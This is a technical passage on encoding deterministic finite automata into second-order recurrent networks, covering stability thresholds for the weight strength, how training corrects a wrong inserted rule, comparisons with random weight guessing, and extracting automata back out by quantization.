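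Later theoretical work uses the same idea of restoring signals at each step. Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy*, restate a lemma that if every signal is less than ½ away from its ideal value of 0 or 1, a large enough H brings all of them as close to those values as desired in a single step. They also prove that a second-order network with bounded precision needs n + 1 neurons to recognize the language of an n-state DFA, the same number as in Omlin and Giles's encoding. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) applies the argument about stable fixed points to strings of the form aⁿbⁿcⁿ. No DFA can recognize these strings for every n, but the paper covers them only up to a maximum length, which leaves a finite set that a DFA could recognize.

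### Tests on random automata

In their 1994 report, Omlin and Giles tested how much strength is necessary in practice. They encoded randomly generated DFAs with 10, 100 and 1,000 states and raised H from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1. They tested each network on 1,000 random strings at each of the lengths 10, 100 and 1,000. On the longest strings, the networks for the 10-, 100- and 1,000-state DFAs made no errors above H = 6.0, 6.2 and 6.1 respectively. Most of the improvement came between H = 5 and H = 6. The *Constructing* paper gives 6.3 for a test with a 100-state DFA.

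Their worst-case analysis gave a much higher value, 13.8, for the 100-state DFA. An earlier version by Omlin and Giles gave 10.4, but it assumed that each low signal settles where it would alone, so it left out how low signals raise one another.

The gap between about 6 and 13.8 is not surprising. On any one symbol, a DFA with n states has n transitions, so an average of one transition enters each state, though a few states have more. In a random automaton with 100 states, the largest D is typically about 5, and with 1,000 states it is about 6, which puts the thresholds for the state signals at roughly 9.7 and 10.2. Even these are higher than necessary, because the neurons that feed a state with many incoming transitions usually have few inputs themselves, so their signals stay very low. Omlin and Giles mention that weights near 6 also seem common in trained networks, but they cite a personal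 communication for this.

They concluded that typical automata of any size need a strength H of about 6, and then looked for automata that need more. They took ten random 100-state DFAs, picked an accepting state in each, and redirected transitions on 0 to that state, adding another 5% of all states at each step. At each step they recorded the smallest H at which the network classified 100 strings of length 100 correctly. H generally rose until about 75% of the states led to the chosen one. This fits the fixed-point analysis, because the chosen state's neuron now received dozens of low signals whenever the network read a 0 that should have led to a different state.

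Beyond 75%, the necessary H fell again because almost every 0 led to the same accepting state, so the low signals that reached the response neuron mostly pushed it towards the correct output. The values in the graph are all below 11, while the threshold for D = 75 is about 16.2. But the test strings were few and short, and a slow drift like the one in the example could take more than 100 symbols to appear.

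### The response neuron and large automata

The response neuron, S_0, is a special case because every state neuron sends it a signal, however few transitions enter each state. Suppose that on some symbol only one of n states leads to an accepting state. When the network is in that state, the state's neuron adds about 1 to the sum that reaches S_0, and each of the other n − 1 neurons subtracts its low signal. The sum has to stay above ½, so each low signal must be smaller than about 1/(2n).

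A neuron that receives no other input outputs about e^(−H/2) because of its bias, so H must exceed about 2 ln(2n), which is 10.6 for 100 states, 15.2 for 1,000 and 29 for a million. Omlin and Giles prove that, as n grows without limit, the network and the DFA can accept the same language only if H also grows without limit. In their proof, keeping the state signals apart in a large automaton with few transitions into each state requires only a low signal below ⅓, which a fixed H can provide. Guaranteeing the verdict, however, requires low signals that shrink towards zero. The required H grows slowly, by only about 4.6 for each tenfold increase in the number of states.

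At H = 6.1, a typical low signal is close to 0.05. If, on the current symbol, about ten more states lead to rejection than to acceptance, their low signals cancel the advantage of a correct high signal, and the network rejects strings that it should accept. In a random automaton with 1,000 states and evenly split labels, an imbalance of several dozen in either direction is normal. An excess of accepting transitions does less damage, because the bias of S_0 works against it. So the 1,000-state automaton in the test probably had a favorable balance of labels, and another of the same size could easily need a larger H. Since Omlin and Giles report only one automaton of each size, the claim that an H of about 6 works for any size is better supported for the state signals than for the decision to accept or reject.

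### How large the free weights may be

So far all free weights have been zero. In a network that is going to learn, their random starting values in [−W, W] act as noise on the inserted rules. Once again, the worst case is a neuron that should stay low. Two high signals can now reach it through free weights, one from the current state's neuron and one from S_0 if the verdict so far is "accept". Omlin and Giles also count D low signals with a weight of +H and the remaining n − D − 1 low signals with a weight of +W. The neuron's total input is then at most

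−H/2 + 2W + HDx + W(n − D − 1)x

Even if all low signals were exactly zero, 2W would have to be less than H/2, so W can never exceed a quarter of H. The low signals use up much of this margin. For the example automaton, with n = 4 and D = 3, the condition for a low fixed point allows the following values:

| H | Largest W that keeps low signals stable |
|---|---|
| 8.4 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.72 |

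A strength of H = 8.4 is enough for the guarantee without random weights, but it leaves practically no room for them. Raising H to 10 makes room for the small random weights that training usually starts with. At the same strength, a larger automaton tolerates only smaller random weights, because more free weights lead into each neuron. With 100 states, D = 3 and H = 10, the limit on W falls to about 0.13. Omlin and Giles calculated the limits for networks of 10 to 10,000 states and also found that W can grow with H but has to shrink as the network gets larger.

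These limits assume that every random weight has the most harmful sign and the largest permitted size. In a real network about half the free weights are positive and half negative, so the contributions of the many low signals largely cancel. But only two weights carry the two high signals, and both can easily be positive. A W somewhat above the limit is therefore often harmless, but it may destroy a particular transition by chance.

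Omlin and Giles suspect, but have not proved, that their conditions cannot be relaxed if the guarantee is to hold for every distribution of the random weights. Their earlier version left open how likely a network that violates the conditions is to keep the correct language. Knowing that probability would be more useful for rule insertion, because an experimenter draws the weights once and can test the network before training. Choosing a very large H for safety also makes the rules harder for training to change.

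### A simpler way to bound the signals

Carrasco and colleagues reach the same thresholds without analyzing fixed points. They choose two limits, ε₀ and ε₁, and call every output up to ε₀ low and every output from ε₁ upwards high. Values in between are forbidden. Then they check a single step. In their encoding, whose weights are +H or 0, two inequalities are enough:

- σ(H(ε₁ − ½)) ≥ ε₁, so that the weakest permitted high signal produces another high signal.
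- σ(H(Dε₀ − ½)) ≤ ε₀, so that D low signals at their upper limit still produce a low signal.

If both inequalities hold, a valid state code always leads to the next valid state code. Since the start vector is valid, the network stays correct for strings of any length by induction. For D = 3, the ε₀ that permits the smallest H is 0.042, with ε₁ = 0.983 and H = 8.36. This threshold agrees with the fixed-point analysis because the smallest H that satisfies the second inequality is the one at which the curve of f just touches the line.

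In this method, D also has to cover the output neuron. For a DFA, D must be at least the number of accepting states, which is three in the example. An automaton with 100 accepting states therefore needs an H of 16.9 to guarantee the verdict, even if few transitions enter each state. Larger automata can thus need larger weights here as well.

Carrasco and colleagues' proof works for any activation function that is positive, bounded, continuous and strictly increasing, while Omlin and Giles's analysis depends on the shape of the sigmoid function σ. Carrasco and colleagues also extend the result to several first-order networks, including Elman networks, and to Mealy and Moore machines, which are finite-state machines that output a symbol at every step. Their version without biases requires an H less than half as large, 3.59 for four states, but this value depends on the total number of states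 instead of D.

They assume that the network computes without noise, and note that the results could easily be extended to noise of limited size. But as Carrasco and colleagues point out, Maass and Sontag proved in 1999 that recurrent networks with Gaussian noise, which has no size limit, cannot recognize all regular languages. However large H is, a rare disturbance will eventually be large enough to switch a neuron, and a single switch can make the network misclassify a long string.

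Carrasco and colleagues generated random machines with 200 states, removed the useless states, and searched for the smallest H that worked on 200 strings of length 2,000. When outputs only had to fall on the correct side of 0.5, second-order networks with biases needed about 63% of the theoretical value. When every signal also had to stay out of the forbidden interval, they needed about 95%, and some small machines needed 100%. Those machines had a state that leads back to itself on some symbol and that no other state enters on that symbol. The state's neuron repeatedly applies h to its own output, and at the theoretical H the high fixed point lies exactly at ε₁. Any smaller H moves it into the forbidden interval.

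## Training a network that already holds rules

An inserted rule stays stable because its state neurons cancel small disturbances. They also cancel the effects of the small weight changes that gradient descent makes, so training leaves the rule mostly unchanged. This helps when the rule is right, but it makes a wrong rule hard to correct.

### The training algorithm

Giles's group trained its networks with real-time recurrent learning (RTRL), an algorithm that Williams and Zipser published in 1989. The network has a target only for S_0 at the end of a string, but a weight may have had its effect many symbols earlier. RTRL therefore keeps a running record of how strongly each weight has influenced each neuron so far. Let P_i be the derivative of S_i with respect to some weight W_uvw, which is the change in S_i per unit change in that weight. When the network reads symbol a_k, the algorithm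 updates every such derivative:

P_i(t+1) = S_i(t+1)(1 − S_i(t+1)) × [d_iu S_v(t) I_w(t) + Σ_j W_ijk P_j(t)]

Here d_iu is 1 if i = u and 0 otherwise. The first term in the brackets is the weight's direct effect at this step. The sum carries forward the weight's effect on earlier states. The factor in front is the slope of the sigmoid, which is at most 0.25 and falls towards zero as the neuron's output approaches 0 or 1. All derivatives start at zero because the start vector doesn't depend on the weights.

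At the end of the string, the algorithm changes each weight by

ΔW_uvw = α (target − S_0) P_0

where α is the learning rate, a small constant. Giles and colleagues compute the complete gradient in this way and update the weights only after each whole string.

For the example network, RTRL tracks 275 derivatives, five for each of the 50 second-order weights and 5 biases, and needs about 1,400 multiplications per symbol, compared with 25 for running the network. The number of multiplications RTRL needs grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons, so a network for a 100-state DFA over two symbols would need about 200 million per symbol. This is probably one reason the group's learning experiments used small automata.

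### Starting with a few short strings

According to *Giles et al. (1992)*, a textbook entry on the group's journal article of that year, the group began training with a small random subset of the strings. They added a few more randomly chosen strings whenever the network classified this working set perfectly or reached the maximum number of epochs (passes through the set). The network had converged once it classified the whole training set correctly.

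A closely related schedule starts with the shortest strings and adds longer ones. Das, Giles and Sun (1993), in *Using Prior Knowledge in a NNPDA to Learn Context-Free Languages*, measured how much this helps. Their network was a more powerful relative of the second-order network. It had an external stack as extra memory, and each weight multiplied three signals, from a state neuron, an input neuron and the top of the stack. They ran several pairs of simulations, each pair from the same random starting weights, and counted how much text the network read before it had learned the language:

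| Language | Strings, shortest first | Strings, without this order | Characters, shortest first | Characters, without this order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced parentheses | 2,671 | 5,644 | 10,628 | 29,552 |
| Postfix expressions | 8,326 | 15,912 | 31,171 | 82,002 |
| Some a's, then equally many b's | 108,200 | over 200,000 | 358,750 | over 700,000 |

Ordering the strings roughly halved the number of presentations. It reduced the number of characters by an even larger proportion on the first two languages, because the early strings were short. Das and colleagues expect the method to work when the short strings contain simpler versions of the same task.

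The example language only partly meets this condition. Of the 15 strings with up to three symbols, including the empty one, only 000 is outside the language, so a network that accepts everything gets 14 of them right. The first strings that show whether the network retains information about an earlier 000 are 0000 and 0001, the 16th and 17th in order. Short strings are still valuable because an error signal fades quickly as it passes back through a string.

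### Why stable states shrink the gradient

Once the automaton reaches q4, S_4 repeatedly applies the function h to its own output. Omlin and Giles point out that a fixed point is stable only if the function's slope there is less than 1 in absolute value. For h, the slope at a fixed point x is Hx(1 − x).

RTRL multiplies by the same number. Suppose that W_430 influenced S_4 when the third 0 arrived. Each later symbol carries this influence forward through the weight of +H from S_4 to itself and the slope of the sigmoid, so it shrinks by a factor of about Hx(1 − x) per symbol:

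| H | High fixed point | Influence left after one symbol | After ten symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.0001 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.00000002 |
| 12 | 0.997 | 0.03 | less than 10⁻¹⁵ |

The low fixed point has the same slope, so the table also applies to a neuron that is wrongly low. The influence lasts only near H = 4, where the "high" and "low" outputs of 0.63 and 0.37 are hard to tell apart.

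This conflict also arises in networks without inserted rules. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, describe it as the main problem of gradient-based training for recurrent networks. When a network's dynamics let it store information for a long time, backward-flowing error signals tend to decay exponentially. They credit the first proof to Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis. A network that starts from random weights develops the problem gradually, as its states become more stable, while a network with strong inserted rules has it from the first training string.

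One way to keep the error from fading is to give up the restoring effect. In *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber describe a network whose memory cells are linear and feed back to themselves with a constant weight of 1, so the slope is exactly 1 and the error neither grows nor fades. But such a cell doesn't correct small disturbances, and its stored values can drift. To deal with this, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added gates that control what enters a cell and started the input gates almost closed, with biases of −3 and −6. The gates protect a cell's contents by keeping disturbances out, whereas a neuron in Omlin and Giles's encoding cancels disturbances after they enter.

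### Correcting a wrong rule

Suppose someone inserts all eight rules of the example automaton but gets one wrong, writing δ(q3, 0) = q1 instead of δ(q3, 0) = q4. The encoding sets W_130 to +H and, because q1 is an accepting state, also sets W_030 to +H. W_430, which should encode the correct transition, remains a free weight near zero. After a third 0, the network returns to q1 as if no 0 had occurred, and accepts the string.

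The network's classification of 000 is easy to correct. S_3 is high when the third 0 arrives, and W_030 connects it directly to the response neuron. If W_030 falls from H to below about H/2, the network rejects 000 and classifies all 15 strings of up to three symbols correctly. If the working set contains only these strings, no misclassified strings remain to drive other changes. But the network still returns to q1 after 000, so it accepts 0000 and 0001.

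To reject 0001 without damaging other verdicts, training has to change the transition. The error signal must now pass through two neurons, S_0 and the state neuron that had the wrong output one step earlier. Both are on a nearly flat part of the sigmoid. The table gives the size of the change in S_0 per unit change in each weight, calculated with all free weights at zero:

| H | W_030, on 000 | W_011, on 0001 | W_130, on 0001 | W_430, on 0001 |
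|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.064 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| 8 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.0042 | 0.0035 |
| 10 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.00055 | 0.00051 |
| 12 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |

The sensitivity to W_430 falls by a factor of about 350 between H = 6 and H = 12. With a learning rate of 0.5, one presentation of 0001 raises W_430 by 0.013 at H = 6 and by 0.00004 at H = 12. W_430 has to reach about H/2 to switch S_4 on, so it also has twice as far to go at H = 12. The steps get larger as W_430 grows and S_4 leaves the flat part of its curve, but at H = 12 learning starts extremely slowly. Longer strings help even less, since the sensitivity for 00011 is only 0.008 even at H = 6.

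The column for W_011 shows a second problem. This weight encodes a correct rule, "in q1, on 1, go to q1 and accept". The network is in q1 when it reads the last symbol of 0001, so the quickest way to lower S_0 is to weaken that rule. The string's gradient for W_011 is about 2.5 times as large as for W_430 at H = 6, and about 33 times as large at H = 12. Strings such as 1 and 11 push W_011 back up once their own outputs get worse. Early training therefore weakens and restores a correct rule, while the weights that need to change hardly move.

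By comparison, correct strings disturb the correct rules very little. At H = 8, the network outputs 0.982 on the string 1, whose target is 1. The remaining error pushes W_011 slightly upwards, about 60 times less strongly than the string 000 pushes the wrong value of W_030. Training therefore tends to slightly strengthen rules that fit the data.

The network can also learn to reject 0001 in more than one way:

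- W_430 grows past H/2 while W_130 stays high. After 000, both S_4 and S_1 are on. Their effects on S_0 roughly cancel, and the bias leads the network to reject.
- W_130 falls well below H/2 while W_430 stays small. After 000, no state neuron is on, and the bias again leads the network to reject this string and its continuations.
- Both weights change, which restores the intended code.

If W_030 has also fallen, all three repairs classify every string correctly, as long as H is large enough to prevent drift. Only the third replaces the wrong rule with the right one. The first leaves the wrong rule's main weight in place, and the second uses the state in which every neuron is low as a substitute for q4.

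The gradient pushes W_130 down slightly faster than it pushes W_430 up at every value of H in the table, so training might well produce the second repair. At H = 6, that repair would fail on long strings because S_1 would drift until it turned on after about 25 further 1s, as it did in the correctly encoded network, and S_4 would not be on to keep the verdict at "reject". Omlin and Giles reported successful rule correction in their tests, but either kind of repair could have corrected the verdict.

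Part of the slowness comes from using the squared error. It makes the slope of S_0 a factor in every weight change, so a network that is confidently wrong learns slowly. Cross-entropy, another common error measure, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily and cancels this factor. At H = 12, it would make the first change to W_430 about 390 times as large. The change to W_011, the correct rule, would grow by the same factor, however, so it would still be 33 times as large as the change to W_430.

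More informative labels would direct the repair better. Das and colleagues assumed a teacher who knows the grammar and can point to the first symbol after which a string can no longer belong to the language. The network stops reading there and is trained to turn on a designated "dead state" neuron. In the example, q4 is a dead state. The teacher would stop 0001 after the third 0 and require S_4 to be on, so the error would reach W_430 without first passing through S_0. The sensitivity would be 0.059 at H = 6 and 0.0025 at H = 12, the latter about 33 times the value in the table. W_011 would get no gradient from this string, because the network would never read the final 1.

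In Das and colleagues' experiments, this kind of teaching helped most with the hardest languages. The network learned two of the four languages only with the teacher's help, in 150 to 250 epochs, and then classified 96% and 100% of new strings correctly. Balanced parentheses took between 50 and 80 epochs with or without the teacher. The method requires someone who already knows where each string goes wrong, which is much more information than an accept or reject label provides.

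### Choosing a strength for learning

The best value of H for learning is lower than the best value for stability. In the example, the sensitivity to W_430 peaks at about 0.14 near H = 4. At H = 2 it is about half as large, because the inserted rules barely move the network from state to state. But the stability guarantee for this automaton requires H above 8.36.

In *What inductive bias gives good neural network training performance?*, Snyders and Omlin (2000) proposed choosing the strength of the programmed weights by calculating the gradient along their direction and starting training where the gradient is largest. On a benchmark problem from molecular biology, this reduced training time by an average of 60% compared with a random choice of strength. Training time was within 20% of that achievable with the best possible strength, and the difference in accuracy on new cases was not statistically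 significant.

*Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Snyders and Omlin, 2001) applied the same idea to recurrent networks encoded with a DFA. The average saving on benchmark problems was 30%, with near-perfect generalization. This saving is modest compared with the differences in the table of sensitivities, probably because rule strength matters most when a strongly written rule is wrong, and much less when training only has to fill in what is missing.

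### How much faster training becomes

The main evidence for faster training is the tenfold gain from weak hints that Omlin and Giles reported in 1992 and the even larger gains in Giles and Omlin's paper of the same year. The two abstracts don't name the grammars or give the inserted rules, the values of H or the numbers of epochs. The abstract of Giles and Omlin's 1993 article mentions the effect of rules on training but not its size, and the *Constructing* paper gives no figures for its "proportional" gain. These statements show that the researchers saw a large effect on small regular languages, but they are too general to show how the effect depends on the inserted rules.

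Plausibly, even a few rules could help so much because an inserted rule of moderate strength gives the error signal a path back to earlier symbols. If all weights start between −0.1 and 0.1, one neuron's influence on another is at most 0.025 per step, because the slope of the sigmoid is never above 0.25. The gradient therefore vanishes in an untrained network too, and much faster than in a network with stable states at H = 6, where the factor is 0.39. At H = 12 the factor is 0.03, so this advantage is almost gone.

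In experiments with the stack network, setting weights in advance also improved learning. Das and colleagues preset none, one, two or three weights for the postfix language and plotted the error during training. They describe the improvement as typical. They also state that prior knowledge was often necessary to learn nontrivial languages at all, a benefit that a comparison of training times cannot show.

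A hint that only loosely fits the task seems to have much less effect. In 1998, Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues trained Elman networks to predict the next word category in sentences from a primary school reader, as described in *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*. The text had 106 sentences and ten categories, such as noun, verb and sentence boundary. The researchers knew from simple counts that nouns and sentence boundaries were the easiest categories to predict. They initialized a network of 11 hidden neurons with small random weights, then set some of the connections from the "noun" and "sentence boundary" inputs to +4.0.

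The network learned slightly faster, mainly early in the 200 epochs. Setting five or eight connections per category worked better than setting one or all 11. Schellhammer and colleagues say that long enough training would erase any trace of the initial bias.

This result limits the claim about weak hints but does not refute it. The preset weights made certain inputs prominent without specifying what the network should do next, whereas a DFA transition specifies both the new state and whether that state accepts. The task also differed, in that natural sentences do not determine the next category, so no network could have reached zero error. Still, large starting weights based on true statements about the data evidently do not guarantee a tenfold gain.

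Which weights are set matters, as well as how many. In *Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning*, Tonkes, Blair and Wiles took a network that had solved a prediction task and fixed various sets of weights in new networks to its values. Similar sets had very different effects on learning, although every value came from a working solution. This suggests that the gain is not simply proportional to the amount of knowledge inserted. However, fixing a weight is a stronger intervention than giving it a starting value, because training cannot adapt a fixed weight to the rest of the network.

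### Guessing the weights at random

A speed-up also depends on the method it is compared with. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried random guessing on several popular test problems. They drew all weights at random from between −100 and 100, and repeated this until the network's output was within 0.1 of the target on all 100 training strings, which were 500 to 600 symbols long. Every network that passed also classified 100 new strings correctly.

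One of the problems was Tomita-4, the language of the example automaton. The table compares the average number of guesses with the number of training strings that second-order and first-order networks needed in a 1993 study by Miller and Giles, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber report it:

| Language | Guesses, small network | Guesses, network with ten hidden neurons | Training strings in Miller and Giles's study |
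|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita-1 | 182 | 288 | 23,000–46,000 |
| Tomita-2 | 1,511 | 17,953 | 77,000–200,000 |
| Tomita-4 | 13,833 | 35,610 | 46,000–210,000 |

Dividing Miller and Giles's figures for Tomita-4 by ten would leave 4,600 to 21,000 training strings, roughly the number of guesses the small network needed. So if the 1992 experiments used languages as simple as these, a large speed-up may reflect the slow start of gradient descent from small weights as much as the value of the rules.

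The numbers in the table are not directly comparable. Testing each guess means reading at least one string of 500 or more symbols, so 13,833 guesses require at least about seven million symbols. Miller and Giles's training strings had at most ten symbols, which gives no more than 2.1 million for Tomita-4, but gradient training does far more arithmetic per symbol. Guessing may still have taken less computation overall, but the advantage was probably smaller than it looks in the table.

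Guessing succeeds where many weight settings solve the problem. Schmidhuber and colleagues explain that it tends to find regions where the exact values hardly matter. Omlin and Giles's encoding shows why small automata have such regions. Once the strength H is large enough, the network runs the same automaton whether H is 10, 20 or 50. The wide range of starting values also matters. Schmidhuber and colleagues point out that weights drawn from between −0.1 and 0.1 can give quite different results from weights drawn from between −5 and 5.

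They use guessing to find out whether a benchmark is too easy and do not recommend it as a training method. They expect it to fail when a task needs many free weights or very precise ones. Noise alone can slow it down. On the parity problem, which a two-state automaton solves, one network needed 2,906 guesses with clean inputs and 41,400 with noisy ones. They also concede that gradient descent gives reasonable results on the Tomita languages when the training strings are short, like Miller and Giles's.

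The guessing results therefore weaken the case for inserting rules to learn small grammars quickly. They do not affect comparisons between networks that use the same training algorithm and differ only in their inserted rules. They also have little bearing on rule correction, since guessing discards all the weights after every failure, including those that hold correct rules.

A better control for the speed experiments would separate two effects of inserting rules: the network gains true information, and some of its weights become much larger. An experimenter could give a third network the same number of weights at +H and −H as the network with rules, but in random positions. If that third network also learned faster than one with small random weights, part of the gain would come from large weights alone.

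## Reading an automaton back out of the trained network

After training, the weights alone no longer show which automaton the network implements. A wrong rule can remain in the weights while another weight cancels its effect, and the network may represent a state with neurons that no rule assigned to it. Extraction therefore starts from the state neurons' activations as the network processes strings.

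In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) trained a network with four state neurons to recognize strings without 000, and plotted its state vectors, each of which lists the outputs of all the state neurons after a given symbol. The vectors tended to form clusters, and Omlin and Giles assume that groups of these clusters correspond to the states of the DFA the network has learned. If so, the moves from cluster to cluster are the DFA's transitions.

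### The quantization algorithm

Giles and colleagues had already used the algorithm in their 1992 learning experiments. It finds the clusters by laying a grid over the space of possible state vectors:

1. Choose a quantization level q and cut the output range of every state neuron into q equal intervals. With N state neurons, this gives q^N cells.
2. Set the network to its start vector. The cell that contains this vector becomes the start state of the DFA. It is an accepting state if the response neuron S_0 is above 0.5.
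3. From this vector, run the network for one step on each symbol of the alphabet, and note the cell in which each new vector lands.
4. If the cell is new, create a DFA state for it, label it according to S_0, and keep the vector as the cell's representative. If the search has reached the cell before, only record the transition and follow that path no further. A move back into the same cell becomes a self-loop.
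5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every new state, in the order in which the states appeared, always continuing from the representative vector. Stop when every state has a transition for every symbol.
6. Minimize the resulting DFA by merging states that no continuation of the string can tell apart.

The search always ends because the number of cells is finite, and it is usually short because it visits only cells that the network reaches from its start vector.

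Extraction is easiest from a network that holds the complete inserted code. In the example network with H = 8 and all free weights at zero, every output reached during the search is below 0.03 or above 0.97. For any q from 2 to 10, the search therefore visits exactly four cells and gives the correct automaton after eight network steps, although the grid has 32 cells at q = 2 and 100,000 at q = 10.

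Step 5 saves the most work but discards information. Many vectors can fall into one cell, and the algorithm follows only the first. If two vectors in the cell would lead to different cells, the order of the search decides which transition ends up in the DFA. When q is odd, the accept label also depends on the first vector, because the middle interval spans 0.5.

### A worked example with two neurons

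Omlin and Giles illustrate the algorithm with a network of two state neurons and q = 3, which gives nine cells. They number the cells in the order the search reaches them. The start vector lies in cell 1, which is accepting. The network stays in cell 1 on a 1 and moves to cell 2 on a 0. Their text swaps these two symbols, but that must be a slip, since the automaton would then accept 000.

From cell 2, a 0 leads to cell 3 and a 1 to cell 4. A third 0 in a row takes the network from cell 3 to a rejecting cell. The search ends with six states, and three of the nine cells remain unvisited:

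| Cell | First string to reach it | Verdict | Matching state of the example automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty string | accept | q1 |
| 2 | 0 | accept | q2 |
| 3 | 00 | accept | q3 |
| 4 | 01 | accept | q1 |
| 5 | 000 | reject | q4 |
| 6 | 0000 or 0001 | reject | q4 |

Minimization begins by separating the accepting cells 1 to 4 from the rejecting cells 5 and 6. Among the accepting cells, only cell 3 leads to a rejecting cell on a 0, so it becomes its own group. Of the remaining accepting cells, only cell 2 leads to cell 3 on a 0, so it separates as well. Cells 1 and 4 are equivalent, as are cells 5 and 6, and merging each pair gives the four-state automaton for strings without 000.

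The network represented "no trailing 0" in two different regions of its state space, depending on whether it had read a 0 yet. This difference never affects whether a string is accepted, so minimizing the DFA removes it.

### Choosing among several automata

Changing q can change the extracted DFA. Omlin and Giles call a DFA consistent if it classifies every training string correctly, and they often extracted several consistent DFAs from a single network. In one case, the DFAs for q = 3, q = 6 and q = 8 were all consistent with 1,000 training strings. The DFA for q = 3 was identical to the automaton that had generated the strings. The other two were larger and made errors on new strings, though the DFA for q = 8 made fewer than the DFA for q = 6.

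A researcher could hold back some of the labeled strings to pick the best DFA, but the network would then have less to learn from. To avoid this, Omlin and Giles propose extracting with q = 2, then q = 3, and so on, and taking the first consistent DFA. In all their experiments, this was also the consistent DFA with the fewest states.

They justify the rule with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, and suspect that large DFAs overfit the training strings. But they only conjecture that the first consistent DFA is always the best. It is the smallest consistent DFA among at most nine candidates, all from the same network, so a smaller DFA that fits the strings may exist.

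### Ten states in eight neurons

The main test used a randomly generated DFA with ten states over the symbols 0 and 1. Omlin and Giles took 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, alternating between accepted and rejected ones, and formed five training sets from the first 1,000, 700, 300, 100 and 50. They trained 25 networks with eight state neurons on each set, using random initial weights between −1 and 1 and starting with the shortest strings. Then they extracted DFAs from every network, using values of q from 2 to 10, and discarded the inconsistent ones.

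The table gives the average percentage of errors on all strings of up to 15 symbols and on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000:

| Training strings | Networks, up to 15 | Smallest consistent DFA, up to 15 | Other consistent DFAs, up to 15 | Networks, length 1,000 | Smallest consistent DFA, length 1,000 | Other consistent DFAs, length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 4.59 | 0.02 | 4.41 |
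| 700 | 1.63 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 7.68 | 0.92 | 6.79 |
| 300 | 9.74 | 3.21 | 4.93 | 25.89 | 12.39 | 24.93 |
| 100 | 38.09 | 38.19 | 38.63 | 47.47 | 37.38 | 40.82 |
| 50 | 57.96 | 39.53 | 38.54 | 60.24 | 41.70 | 40.97 |

With 1,000 training strings, the smallest consistent DFAs are almost perfect. Their advantage shrinks as the training set gets smaller. With 100 strings, the networks are close to guessing on long strings, and the best DFAs are wrong more than a third of the time. With 50 strings, the smallest consistent DFA is slightly worse than the others, but the confidence intervals overlap. Extraction can correct errors in a network that has roughly learned the language, but it can't add information that was missing from the training strings.

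Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors on long strings to drifting internal states. The results only partly support this, because most of the errors evidently arise within the first 100 symbols. After training on 1,000 strings, the average error rises from 0.84% on short strings to 4.61% at length 100, and is about the same, 4.59%, at length 1,000.

These networks had eight neurons for ten states, so they again could not use one neuron per state. This does not affect extraction, because the algorithm works with cells of the whole state space. But an extracted state does not correspond to a particular neuron, which makes it harder to compare the extracted automaton with inserted rules.

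### Why a better automaton is not a faithful copy

On the same strings of length 1,000, the best-trained networks misclassify 4.59% and their smallest consistent DFAs misclassify 0.02%. On average, a DFA must therefore disagree with its network on about 4.6% of the strings or more. The DFAs describe the language very well, but they leave out nearly all of the networks' errors.

The encoded network that drifts at H = 6 shows how extraction can miss faults. With the accept and reject labels swapped, the network should accept the strings that contain 000, but it wrongly rejects 000 followed by 23 or more 1s. Extraction with q = 2 nevertheless gives the correct four-state automaton. After 0001, the state vector is still in the same cell as after 000, so the algorithm records a self-loop and never runs the network on the 22 further 1s that would expose the error. In effect, each return to a known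 cell resets the vector to that cell's representative and cancels the drift.

A finer grid could follow the drift, but S_1 rises so slowly that q would have to be on the order of 100. The extracted DFA would then need more than 20 extra states to count the 1s. It would also reproduce the network's mistake, which would make it more faithful to the network than the four-state automaton but less accurate.

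The ten-state experiment fits this explanation. On strings of length 1,000, the other consistent DFAs, which come from finer grids, have error rates close to those of the networks for the three largest training sets: 4.41% for the DFAs against 4.59% for the networks, 6.79% against 7.68%, and 24.93% against 25.89%. So some of what Omlin and Giles call overfitting may be accurate copying of a faulty network. The averages can't show whether it is, because a DFA and a network can have equal error rates but misclassify different strings. Comparing their classifications of each string would test this directly.

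The selection rule scores each DFA against the correct labels of the training strings, which increases the difference between the chosen DFA and the network. This is sensible if the goal is to find the language, but a researcher who wants to know what training did to the network should choose the DFA that agrees with the network most often, including on strings the network gets wrong.

### Does the network have states at all?

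The algorithm returns a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) for every network. It always terminates because there are finitely many cells, and it never finds two different transitions for the same state and symbol because it follows only one vector per cell. Extracting a DFA is therefore not evidence that the network works like one.

This is close to John Kolen's objection in *Fool's Gold* (1994). In automata theory, two situations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs, whereas a grid groups vectors because they are near each other. In some networks, nearby vectors move apart exponentially, so smaller cells only delay the step at which vectors from the same cell give different outputs. Kolen's example is a network with three state neurons and no input, which he started from 1,000 points within a distance of 0.01 of each other. After 17 steps,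 some of the points gave one output and some the other, and after 50 steps they had spread across the whole region in which the network moves.

His other example is a dot on a spinning wheel. At regular intervals, an observer records "l" or "r" for the left or right half of the wheel, depending on where the dot is. Wheels of different speeds produce runs of r's followed by runs of l's that are almost equally long. Describing all these sequences requires a context-free grammar, so no DFA can recognize them. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the sequences require a context-sensitive grammar, which is more complex. The wheel is the same in both cases, so Kolen concludes that the apparent complexity comes from how the observer divides the space.

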